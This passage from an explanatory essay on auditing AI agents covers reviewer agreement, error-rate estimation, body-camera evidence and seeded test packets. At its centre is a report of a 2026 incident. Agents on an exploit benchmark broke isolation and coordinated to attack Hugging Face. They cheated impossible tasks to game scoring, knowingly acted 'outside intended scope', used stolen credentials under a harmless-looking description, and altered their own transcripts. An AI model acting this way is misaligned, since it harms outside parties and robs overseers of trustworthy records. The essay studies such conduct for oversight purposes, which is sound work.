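The same study also shows that a judge can be consistent without being accurate. Im had an AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, judge each of 2,160 conversations twice. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of them, but matched the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with a prepared answer, in only 56.2%. It also passed all 11 labelled conversations in which the annotators had confirmed that the agent made a forbidden change. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of these. When Im also gave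 it the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the annotators had found nothing wrong.

### Strict and lenient readings of one standard

A written scoring guide doesn't remove this kind of disagreement. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of whether AI systems have properties that could make them hard to control, such as strategic deception. Three of the researchers judged whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered enough of it, and whether its findings would apply outside the laboratory. For each question they chose "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient".

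All three raters chose the same answer for 60% of the 75 scores. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.24, while AC1 was 0.67. The two statistics differ because 78.7% of the ratings were "proceed with caution". The raters scored separately, but they may have seen the same AI-written assessments of the studies, which could have made them agree more.

Small differences in strictness mattered because a single rating of "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". The three raters gave three different answers on whether one study of strategic deception measured the right thing. They settled on "proceed with caution", so the study counted as weak evidence of deception rather than speculative evidence.

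Uuk and colleagues then estimated how stricter and more lenient raters would have applied the same guide. They had rated the evidence as speculative for one of the eight properties. They estimated that a strict rater would do so for six and a lenient rater for none. The verdict on situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge of itself and its circumstances, ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible". These are the researchers' own scenarios, not scores from other raters, but they show how much a verdict can depend on where a rater sets a threshold that the guide doesn't specify.

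The effect on an audit could be large. Suppose that among 1,000 packets, 20 contain a clear violation and another 40 depend on what "still in use" means. One reviewer reads the phrase strictly and the other leniently, and neither makes any factual mistakes. The strict reviewer makes 60 adverse findings and the lenient one makes 20. They agree on 96% of packets, with a kappa of 0.48. On a panel of three, whether the agent receives an adverse finding in those 40 cases depends on whether at least two members read the phrase strictly.

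Doctors have the same difficulty with the term "diagnostic error". *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) lists three definitions. One counts any failure in the process that leads to a delayed diagnosis, while another counts only missed opportunities. The paper describes a woman who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. The doctor considered a blocked bowel but, to spare her a scan, agreed with her to try a constipation medicine first. She returned the next day with a bowel blocked by a hernia.

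Most experts in a group that discussed the case would have called it a delayed diagnosis if a hernia had been likely on the first day. If a hernia had been very unlikely, waiting could have been good practice. That condition is clear, but applying it requires estimating how likely a hernia seemed on the first day, before anyone knew the outcome. Zwaan and Singh recommend replacing yes-or-no verdicts with a scale, such as a six-level one running from virtually no evidence of an error to virtual certainty. A scale shows which cases were close, but not whether they were close because the evidence was thin or because the rule was unclear.

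### Estimating accuracy from votes

If the rule is clear and each case has a true answer, the pattern of votes contains some information about how often reviewers are right. Latent-class models treat the true answer for each case as a hidden (latent) category and estimate the base rate and error rates that best explain the votes. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published an influential version in 1979 for clinicians who had assessed the same patients differently. Their method starts with a guess at the true answers, calculates each person's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

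The simplest useful case has three equally accurate reviewers whose errors are independent. Suppose they vote on 1,000 packets, with these results:

| Votes for an adverse finding | Packets |
|---|---|
| Three | 103 |
| Two | 98 |
| One | 214 |
| None | 585 |

Three numbers summarise the table. A given reviewer convicts in 24% of packets (*m*₁), a given pair both convict in 13.6% (*m*₂), and all three convict in 10.3% (*m*₃). With base rate *b*, independence implies that

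*m*₁ = *b* × *TPR* + (1 − *b*) × *FPR*

*m*₂ = *b* × *TPR*² + (1 − *b*) × *FPR*²

*m*₃ = *b* × *TPR*³ + (1 − *b*) × *FPR*³

That makes three equations with three unknowns. Rearranging them gives

*TPR* + *FPR* = (*m*₃ − *m*₁*m*₂) / (*m*₂ − *m*₁²) = 0.90

*TPR* × *FPR* = 0.90 × *m*₁ − *m*₂ = 0.08

The numbers that add up to 0.90 and multiply to 0.08 are 0.80 and 0.10. If the reviewers do better than guessing, 0.80 must be the true-positive rate and 0.10 the false-positive rate. The first equation then gives a base rate of (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. We have recovered both error rates and the base rate without knowing the truth about any packet. With only two reviewers there would be no *m*₃, and many combinations of rates would fit the votes equally well.

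The squares and cubes in these equations come from assuming that reviewers err independently, which is false when they share a misleading packet. Suppose again that 10% of packets are misleading, and that each reviewer convicts in 80% of the cases that look like violations and 10% of those that look clean. The model would again estimate a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, because it measures how well reviewers judge what a case looks like. Measured against what actually happened, the rates are 73% and 17%.

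The error is far worse for a unanimous panel. Three independent reviewers with a false-positive rate of 10% would all convict in 0.1% of clean cases, but in 5.2% with the misleading packets. No one could detect the problem from the votes, because the votes would fit the model perfectly.

*The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* applied a latent-class model to several doctors' ratings of each death. The doctors disagreed so much that the model could not separate its categories cleanly, and the researchers could not be sure that deaths it classed as possibly preventable really were. They also warned that every reviewer knew the patient had died. All the reviewers would share any resulting hindsight bias, so comparing their ratings could not remove it.

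### Judges and juries

The statistician Bruce Spencer made a similar estimate for juries in 2007. He used a set of American criminal cases in which the judge had also recorded a verdict, and he did not assume that the judge was right. If judge and jury are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so

share of cases in which they agree = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

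If judge and jury agreed in 75% of cases, for example, this simple equation would imply that each was right about 85% of the time. Spencer accounted for more factors and estimated that the juries were right in at most 87% of cases. He gave this as an upper limit because judges and juries hear the same trial and may be misled in the same way, which makes them agree more often than their accuracy alone would.

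With stronger assumptions, he estimated that the juries convicted 25% of innocent defendants and acquitted 14% of guilty ones. He also estimated that 10% of the convictions were false. This share is lower than the 25% false-positive rate because most defendants were probably guilty. If 720 of 1,000 defendants are guilty, juries convict about 620 of them and 70 of the 280 innocent defendants, so about 10% of the 690 convictions are false.

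These estimates are uncertain. The 25% estimate had a standard error of seven percentage points, and Spencer cautioned that the cases were not a representative sample.

### Truth that emerges later

A different approach is to wait for better evidence. DNA tests, confessions by other people and new witnesses sometimes show that a court convicted an innocent person. Counting these exonerations would badly underestimate the errors, because in most cases nobody keeps looking for evidence after the trial. Death sentences are an exception because lawyers and courts examine these cases unusually closely while an execution is still possible, so a false conviction is much more likely to be discovered.

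In a study published in 2014, Samuel Gross and his colleagues followed 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States between 1973 and 2004. Of these, 117 (1.6%) had been exonerated. But many of the others had left death row because a court had reduced their sentence to life imprisonment, after which the search for errors mostly stopped.

Gross's group corrected for this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients drop out of a trial. Suppose 1,000 people are on death row, and 2% of those still there are exonerated in each of two decades. In the first decade, 20 are exonerated. Half of the remaining 980 then move to life sentences, so in the second decade only about 10 of the other 490 are exonerated. A simple count gives 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. If nobody had moved to a life sentence, the figure would have been 1 − 0.98², or about 4%.

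Gross's group applied the method to the real data and estimated that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death would be exonerated if they all remained under that sentence indefinitely. The calculation assumes that people who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. The group thought they were, if anything, more likely to be innocent, because doubts about guilt are a reason to reduce a sentence. Some innocent people would also never be able to prove their innocence. Both factors would make the true share of innocent people higher than the estimate, but a few of those exonerated may have been guilty, which would make it lower.

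The 4.1% is a share of death sentences, not a false-positive rate. To get the false-positive rate, we would also need to know how many innocent people faced a possible death sentence and escaped it, which we can't learn from exonerations. With 41 false death sentences in 1,000, the false-positive rate would be 41% if another 59 innocent defendants escaped a death sentence, and 1% if another 4,059 did.

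An organisation could follow up its audits in the same way, by checking how many adverse findings turn out to be wrong when somebody recovers a lost log. It would have to search for such evidence deliberately, because an AI agent has no lawyer trying to prove its innocence. Reopening only the adverse findings would also not reveal any violations the panel had missed.

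## Investigations in the field and the records they depend on

A recovered log can correct one finding, but when a city gives its police officers cameras, investigators get a new kind of record for many complaints at once. Researchers can then measure how the findings change. Nobody has comparable figures for AI agents, but an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how much one account can change as investigators receive more records.

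### Police complaints before and after body cameras

Chicago equipped its patrol officers with body cameras one police district at a time between June 2016 and December 2017. *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct* (Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues, 2021) covers 2,117 complaints from 2013 to 2020 that ended in a finding. It excludes domestic violence cases, which officers are unlikely to film, and complaints from people in custody, where fixed cameras were already running.

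Chicago's oversight agency can reach four findings. "Sustained" is a finding against the officer, and "not sustained" means there was too little evidence to decide. "Unfounded" means the allegation was false, and "exonerated" means the officer did what the complaint described but broke no rule. The last column of the table gives the researchers' estimate of how much of the change the cameras caused.

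| Finding | District without cameras (1,575 complaints) | District with cameras (542 complaints) | Estimated effect of cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained | 15.4% | 33.0% | +9.9 points |
| Not sustained | 48.6% | 16.8% | −5.5 points |
| Unfounded | 33.2% | 25.5% | −1.6 points |
| Exonerated | 2.8% | 24.7% | −2.8 points |

The raw share of complaints left undecided fell from almost half to one in six, and the share with adverse findings doubled. But most complaints from districts with cameras are more recent, and other things changed in Chicago over those years, including the agency that investigated complaints.

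To isolate the effect of the cameras, Çubukçu and colleagues compared the change in districts that had received cameras with the change over the same period in districts still waiting for them, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if sustained findings rose from 15% to 35% in a district with new cameras and from 15% to 25% in one without, the estimated effect of the cameras would be the extra 10 percentage points. The researchers also adjusted for the season, for lasting differences between districts, and for the age, race and gender of complainants and officers.

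Exonerations rose by 22 points in the raw figures, but after adjustment the estimated effect of cameras on them is slightly negative. The rise probably had other causes, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the cameras' effect.

The remaining effects are uncertain. The 95% interval for the effect on sustained findings runs from about zero to 20 points, and the interval for undecided complaints from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 5. The abstract of the journal version, *The Effect of Body-Worn Cameras on the Adjudication of Citizen Complaints* (2023), reports a significant decrease in undecided complaints. The working paper's evidence for this decrease comes from separate estimates for each three-month period. Undecided findings fell by 12 points in the second quarter after the cameras arrived and by 17 in the third, but hardly at all in the fourth.

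The method also assumes that districts with and without cameras would otherwise have changed in the same way. Çubukçu and colleagues checked whether the districts' findings had been diverging before the cameras arrived and found no significant differences. But this check could have missed large differences. One that it tested was 13.7 points, larger than the estimated effect of the cameras, and still not statistically significant.

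### Why more adverse findings may not mean better ones

Çubukçu and colleagues interpret the changes as a sign that footage gives investigators more objective evidence. That is plausible, particularly when an officer and a complainant contradict each other and there are no other witnesses. But nobody knew which complaints were true, so the study couldn't measure true-positive or false-positive rates.

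Investigators can sustain a larger share of complaints without judging them more accurately. Suppose people file 1,000 complaints, of which 200 are true, and investigators sustain 70% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. They sustain 156 complaints, or 15.6%. Cameras then discourage half of the false complaints. With the same error rates, investigators now sustain 148 out of 600, or 24.7%. This nine-point increase is about what the Chicago study estimated.

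Several earlier studies found that complaints fell after officers began wearing cameras, and Çubukçu and colleagues say it is unclear whether officers behaved better or people filed fewer false complaints. They found that the racial mix of complainants didn't change with the cameras, but this is little evidence of whether the complaints were true. Investigators might also have become more willing to make adverse findings, which would raise both error rates. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give reviewers the same complaints with and without the footage.

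The racial gap in undecided complaints also narrowed. Without cameras, 53% of complaints by Black people ended as "not sustained", compared with 38% of complaints by white people. With cameras, the figures were 18% and 16%. The adjusted estimates are in the same direction but imprecise. If complaints by Black people had more often lacked the evidence needed to decide them, the footage may have corrected some of that. The gap in sustained findings did not close. With cameras, the raw figures were 31% for Black complainants and 45% for white ones.

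The data show whether a district had cameras, but not whether an officer switched one on or whether it recorded the disputed act. Investigators also depend on the police for footage. Even in Chicago, where they can view it directly, they may need police help to find the right video. Çubukçu and colleagues cite a ProPublica article reporting that New York's police had withheld video from the city's complaint board in at least a couple of cases, despite a legal duty to cooperate. The article also reported that the board sustained complaints twice as often when it had footage, though those cases may have differed in other ways.

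### Six days with the records of an AI incident

AI developers likewise control the records of their own agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

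Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found when OpenAI let them investigate at its offices for six days, spread over three visits. All three were outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The investigators relied mainly on two sets of records. One was a copy of the agents' message board, with 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and the investigators put the total at over 70,000 separate messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it.

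| Visit | Records | Effect on the account |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries, then about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, the full board | The draft said that the investigators could not draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The full board and about 285 transcripts | They traced some messages to their authors and found that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
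| 15–16 August | The full board and about 1,300 transcripts | They could follow who wrote and read most messages, and discovered that agents had altered some transcripts |

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This is a reasonable way to find important transcripts quickly, but it doesn't measure how many others the search missed. To find out, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced about a quarter of them. Allowing for agents that the search had missed, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

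After that, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators sampled another 100 messages. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them, a likely author for six more, and neither for the last one. This suggests, with some uncertainty because of the sample size, that no more than about 5% of the messages came from agents outside the set.

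The wider records corrected mistakes and added detail. The investigators first thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in messages, referred to a project stage. On their third visit, they learned that it was part of the names of two agents, one of which had assigned work to many others. They had also searched the earlier transcripts for deception without noticing the alterations. Anyone who stopped after the first visit would have known that the attack took place, but not how the agents organised it or that some of the evidence was false.

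### Which records showed motive

The board records what agents told one another, but Wijk and colleagues found many messages hard to understand without the surrounding transcript. They relied mainly on the agents' written reasoning to judge motive.

They conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face more to learn how ExploitGym scored their work than to steal answers. Many of the agents' tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, so the agents looked for ways to pass by cheating. They had worked out how to produce the right answers within hours, but they believed another program would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained improperly.

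In fact, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had. To understand what happened, a panel needs both the agents' reasoning, which shows what they believed, and OpenAI's test settings, which show that they were wrong. A panel with only the settings would see no point in the agents' interest in the scoring program.

It is clearer that the agents had both motives than which motive was stronger. An AI tool read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and recorded every reason they gave. Of these agents, 97 were interested in the scoring program and 89 in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the tool had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard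 to tell apart and that they did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

The reasoning also shows that agents knew they were going beyond their instructions. One wrote that an attack on outside systems was "outside intended scope", then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. It mentioned the limit before it acted, so it probably didn't misunderstand it. The charity's panel lacked this kind of evidence when it wanted to know whether its agent had considered the manager's condition. But the systematic check behind this conclusion covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was among all 700 attackers.

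An agent's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its actions, but it deserves some weight here. The agents openly described their own cheating, which an agent trying to look innocent would avoid. A search of all the transcripts also found no agent planning to falsify its reasoning to fool the scoring program. The reasoning is weaker evidence about motives it doesn't mention. Wijk and colleagues found only a few weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, but an agent might have had that aim without writing it down, or the search might have missed it.

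The same caution applies to the investigators' finding that no agent tried to warn a human. They searched for such attempts and got ten results, but on closer reading only three to six showed an agent even considering a warning. Checking the results removed false positives but couldn't reveal cases the search had missed.

### Missing and altered records

Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators counted at least 96 altered transcripts, but their search missed some cases they knew about from other evidence, so the real number is probably higher. All the alterations they found were small tests and easy to recognise.

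The investigators found no subtle or extensive alterations, but they could not rule them out, since a successful alteration might leave no trace. Wijk and colleagues argue that agents would be unlikely to go straight from crude tests to perfect forgeries, so the search would probably have found something in between. The argument is sensible, but it relies on a search that sometimes missed even crude alterations.

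An altered transcript is more dangerous to a panel than a missing one, because reviewers can see a gap but may mistake a false entry for what happened. The best protection is a second record that the agent couldn't have changed at the same time. In this incident, investigators could compare an agent's transcript with its messages on the board and with the transcripts of agents that replied.

The board was not completely secure either. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it, and OpenAI did not copy it until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the board much, because the agents had little reason to and their observed attempts had failed. An earlier copy would have removed much of the doubt.

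Ordinary gaps were more common than alterations. Most transcripts lacked a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' environments sometimes restarted and lost recent records. The investigators estimate that restarts erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. After one restart, an agent noticed messages from itself that it didn't remember sending, which were still on the board but missing from the transcript.

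The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Agents sometimes learned the time, for example by asking the computer for the date, and the investigators used these known times to estimate when the actions in between happened. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and tried to predict them. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the true time, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was wrong by about nine hours. But known times tended to occur close together, so this test was easier than estimating times in long stretches without one.

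An error of a few minutes could decide the verdict in the charity's case, because the agent asked its question only two minutes before deleting the file. The same error would hardly matter in a history of events over several days.

### Relying on AI tools to read the file

No panel could have read this evidence in full. Many transcripts were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that AI models process). If each of the 1,300 transcripts had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 65,000 hours, which is more than 30 years of full-time work for one person.

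The investigators used AI agents to search the transcripts, summarise them and pick out passages for a person to read. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. Wijk and colleagues say these tools were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The tools also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check fully.

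Some errors favoured the agents under investigation. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's software under a harmless-sounding description. The summary produced by one tool did not make the deception clear. When the investigators ran another tool to check the episode again, its output suggested that the first tool might have overstated how serious the behaviour was.

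The tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific sign that the model had lied to protect the agents, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. A different model might have made different mistakes, so comparing two models' answers would give some protection, though not against passages that mislead both.

The counts also depended on the definition used. With a strict definition, the tools found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in altering their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used a looser definition and included some other kinds of tampering, were around 50%. A panel given such a figure needs to know what the tool was set to count, and should read some of the passages it rejected as well as those it selected.

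### Terms of access

OpenAI set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. One, added at OpenAI's request, was whether ExploitGym's design had contributed to the behaviour. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The dates excluded similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, and further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

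The investigators were free to describe the broad terms of their access, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had included more than 100, and they had to paraphrase the others they used, so readers can't check those paraphrases against the original wording.

Critics objected that an investigation on these terms was not independent. OpenAI controlled the scope and the records, could delete material, and would decide whether to invite the same investigators back after another incident. Critics also thought that three people were too few, and that having a model examine misconduct by copies of itself could fail badly if models ever colluded seriously. Others replied that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice and given them more data when they reported gaps.

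Wijk and colleagues answer some of these objections in the report. They took no payment beyond the free computing. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions on the questions they were asked.

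That statement gives readers some assurance that nothing was secretly deleted, but none that the investigators were free to pursue every question. The investigators' confidence also doesn't rule out an unconscious bias like the one Murrie found in forensic experts. The strongest evidence in their favour is that they twice submitted drafts in which they called the records inadequate, and that they published findings that embarrassed the company.

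An organisation commissioning an audit could avoid some of these problems by agreeing the terms before anything goes wrong. The agreement could let reviewers choose their own samples, look beyond the agreed dates if the evidence leads there, and state publicly what they asked for and didn't receive. A company may have good reasons to keep some material secret, but someone outside the company could decide whether a deletion is justified.

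### What to put in an AI audit packet

Together, the recommendations of Ezell and colleagues, the Singapore Consensus and Zhao and colleagues cover an agent's actions, tools and reasoning, the policy it had to follow and the completeness of the records. The Hugging Face incident gives reasons to add messages between agents and an account of how the records were selected. The table combines these items and links each record to the question it can help answer.

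| Record | Question it helps answer | What it cannot settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions and the policy in force at the time | What was the agent allowed to do? | How to apply an ambiguous rule |
| Each action with its inputs, result and time, stored where the agent cannot edit it | What did the agent do, and in what order? | Whether the agent had permission |
| The agent's written reasoning | Did the agent notice the rule, and what was it trying to achieve? | Motives that it did not write down |
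| Messages with people and other agents | Did anyone request or approve the action? | Whether a person understood what they approved |
| Settings, tools and permissions | What could the agent see and do, and were its beliefs correct? | What the agent actually did |
| A list of gaps, search methods and removed material | Does a missing record mean that nothing happened? | What the missing record contained |

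Nobody has tested this whole list by giving some panels everything on it and others less, but there is some evidence for particular items. Logs and code helped Luo's AI auditor, but Shenoy's human auditors had them too and did little better than guessing. Chicago's cameras probably changed investigators' findings, but may not have changed how accurate those findings were. Shenoy's packets left out written reasoning, so that experiment can't show its value.

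The completeness check has the most direct practical support. Wijk and colleagues traced random messages from the board to the transcripts and found that about 70% of the relevant activity was missing, which led OpenAI to supply a better set. An ordinary organisation can do the same with two independent logs by picking 20 events at random from one and looking for them in the other. If five are missing, reviewers should be very reluctant to treat a missing approval as proof that nobody gave it.

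The check works only if the second log is independent. If a single crash stops both logs, they will have the same gap and still match. The check also can't find events that neither log was designed to record.

Reviewers may miss the important page in a longer packet. The person preparing it could give the panel a short set of records for each disputed question and keep the full archive available for searches. An AI tool could help prepare the short set, provided every statement in its summary cites a record that a reviewer can open.

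The charity's panel already knew about the gap in the agent's log. If its packet had included a list of gaps, the panel would also have known which other systems might have recorded the missing events. The manager's phone, for example, might have recorded a question sent to her at 14:04.

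## How to test a panel's competence

If the charity found the manager's "yes", it would know that its panel got one case wrong, but not how often the panel errs. To learn that, it would need many cases with known answers, which it can make itself as seeded packets. These are test packets whose true answers the testers know and the reviewers don't. With the panel's findings on enough of them, the charity can measure its true-positive and false-positive rates directly.

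The design below is a proposal, but most of its parts have been used before. Shenoy and colleagues gave auditors clean and sabotaged versions of the same research projects, and Plaum's group gave doctors the same case with different outcomes. Nobody appears to have varied both the records and the outcome in audit packets, or to have compared a panel's verdicts on such packets with its members' earlier votes.

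### Building the packets

Testers would run an AI agent in a copy of an ordinary office system, with invented staff and files, and record everything. Each task would produce two packets for reviewers to judge. For example, the agent might delete the file budget_v3 without asking in one packet, and ask first and get the manager's agreement in the other. Pairing the packets this way stops reviewers from scoring well just by learning which kinds of task usually contain violations. The rule reviewers apply has to be precise enough to give every case an answer, so a phrase like "still in use" is too vague.

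The clean packets should also include honest mistakes, or a reviewer who flags anything untidy would get full marks. For example, the agent might retry a failed command three times, or open the wrong folder and then correct itself. Testers should decide beforehand which mistakes count as violations. Under Shenoy's instructions, messy code, known logging failures and errors corrected before they affected the result did not count as sabotage.

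A second person should work out each answer from the full recording, because answer keys can be wrong. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a drug test in which an analyst reported methamphetamine and cocaine when the testers expected only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the testers had contaminated the sample.

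The packets should also vary in difficulty, which testers can partly predict. Before any audits took place, Shenoy's saboteur rated how easy each attack would be to catch, and the ratings correlated moderately with the human auditors' scores (0.53). No human or AI auditor found any of the planted flaws in the three packets rated hardest. Every panel would do very badly on a test made up only of such packets, but leaving them out would overstate most panels' competence.

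Kellman, Mnookin and colleagues (2014), in *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*, predicted the difficulty of fingerprint comparisons reasonably well from measurable features such as a print's area and contrast. They argue that a single overall error rate is too coarse because some comparisons are much easier than others. In audits, the length of a log or the number of gaps in it might predict difficulty, but this would need testing.

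### Nine versions of each packet

Each packet would come in nine versions, combining full logs, partial logs or only a written summary with a good, bad or hidden outcome. The outcome should depend on something the agent couldn't see or influence, such as whether the charity had kept a backup. The outcome is then no evidence of whether the agent broke the rule, so if panels make more adverse findings when it is bad than when it is good, the difference is bias.

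Partial logs should have the gap in the same place in both packets of a pair. If testers removed records only from clean packets, reviewers could learn to treat a gap as a sign of innocence.

With 18 tasks, there would be 36 packets in nine versions each, or 324 combinations of packet and version. Each panel would read one twin from each task, so it would see nine violations and nine clean cases, with one of each in every version. The next panel would read the same twins, but with each task moved to the next version. After nine panels, the panels would switch to the other twin from each task, and after 18 panels every combination would have been read once. No reviewer would see the same task twice.

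The test takes 54 reviewers and would still detect only large effects. It would produce 54 panel verdicts on clean packets with a bad outcome and 54 on clean packets with a good one. If a bad outcome raised false convictions from 16% to 56%, the test would almost certainly detect it, but it would find a statistically significant difference only about a third of the time if the rise were from 10% to 20%.

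When records are missing, testers also need two answer keys, one for what happened and one for what a careful reader could establish from what remains. If the gap covers the moment when the agent would have asked, the right answer for both twins is "cannot tell".

Covert firearms tests at the Houston Forensic Science Center show why testers should record in advance which items are too poor for a definite answer. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports no false identifications or false eliminations, but 225 of the 558 conclusions with a known answer were inconclusive. The testers had not consistently made such a record, so it was hard to say how many of the 225 were justified. They also had to drop 12 other comparisons because they no longer knew which gun had fired each bullet. Either nobody had marked the bullets with invisible ink or the marks had rubbed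 off.

### What reviewers record

Before any discussion, each reviewer would write down a probability that the violation took place, a verdict, and the record that decided it. A reviewer who answers "cannot tell" would name the question they couldn't answer and the record that might settle it. The panel would then meet and give a joint probability and verdict. Comparing the accuracy of the joint verdicts with that of a majority vote of the private verdicts would show whether the meeting improved accuracy.

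| What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | AUROC, calculated from the probabilities |
| Decision threshold | True-positive and false-positive rates, calculated from the verdicts |
| Calibration | Stated probabilities compared with the share of packets that contained violations |
| Use of "cannot tell" | Its share among packets that settle the question, and separately among packets that don't |
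| Reasons | Share of correct adverse findings that name the actual violation |

Testers should ask for one main reason. Shenoy's auditors could make five guesses, and a correct guess counted even if the auditor gave it a low probability and also listed wrong ones. The number of violations in a packet matters too. In one of Shenoy's packets, four of the five auditors fully identified one major flaw, but none of them found the other two.

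The results should also include unfinished packets. According to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022), only two forensic black-box studies had released data detailed enough for outsiders to calculate how many items examiners left unanswered. Publishing the list of packets assigned to each reviewer would avoid this problem.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A reviewer is calibrated if violations turn up as often as the reviewer's probabilities imply. Suppose the charity's three reviewers each judge 20 packets, half of which contain violations. The engineer gives ten packets an 80% probability, and eight of them contain violations. She gives the other ten a 20% probability, and two of them do. She is perfectly calibrated. The compliance officer sorts the packets the same way but gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%. The lawyer gives every packet 50%.

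Overconfidence raises the Brier score, the average squared error of the stated probabilities. For the engineer's first ten packets, the score is

(8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 2 × (0 − 0.8)²) / 10 = 0.16

Her other ten packets give the same result.

| Reviewer | Probabilities given | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 80% and 20% | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| Compliance officer | 99% and 1% | 0.80 | 0.196 |
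| Lawyer | 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 |

The compliance officer separates violations from clean cases as well as the engineer does, but his overconfidence adds 0.036 to his score, the square of the gap between the 99% he stated and the true rate of 80%. The lawyer is also perfectly calibrated, because she always answers 50% and half of the packets contain violations, but her answers don't help separate violations from clean cases. Testers therefore need to report discrimination alongside calibration.

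Calibration in a test doesn't carry over to work with a different base rate. When half of the packets contain violations, an 80% probability means odds of 4 to 1, which come entirely from the evidence in the packet. If only 2% of real packets contain violations, the odds start at 1 to 49, and the same evidence brings them to 4 to 49, or about 7.5%. Testers should tell reviewers the base rate in the test, as Shenoy and colleagues did, and afterwards convert the probabilities to the real base rate.

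Twenty packets are also too few to check anyone's calibration. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time when claiming 90% confidence would usually get at least 16 of 20 such answers right. An overconfident reviewer who is right only 80% of the time would still do so in 63% of tests.

### How many packets a test needs

Suppose a panel makes no false convictions on 60 clean packets. If its true false-positive rate is *p* and the packets are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. At a rate of 5%, that chance is a little under 5%, so a perfect score rules out rates above about 5% with 95% confidence. For *n* clean packets without an error, the upper limit is

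1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Clean packets, no false convictions | Highest plausible false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A 5% limit on false convictions offers little assurance when violations are rare. If 2% of cases involve violations, a panel that catches 80% of them and falsely convicts in 5% of clean cases is right in only about a quarter of its adverse findings.

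To show that its error rate is below 1%, a panel must review about 300 clean packets without an error. If it makes one mistake, it needs about 473 packets. Even good panels will often fail this test. A panel with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of reviewing 300 packets without an error, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. The test would also take each reviewer 450 hours at 90 minutes a packet, or about eleven weeks of full-time work.

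Estimating a panel's true-positive rate requires a separate sample of violations. A panel that catches 48 of 60 violations has an observed rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 89%.

### Why a hundred reviews can be worth thirty

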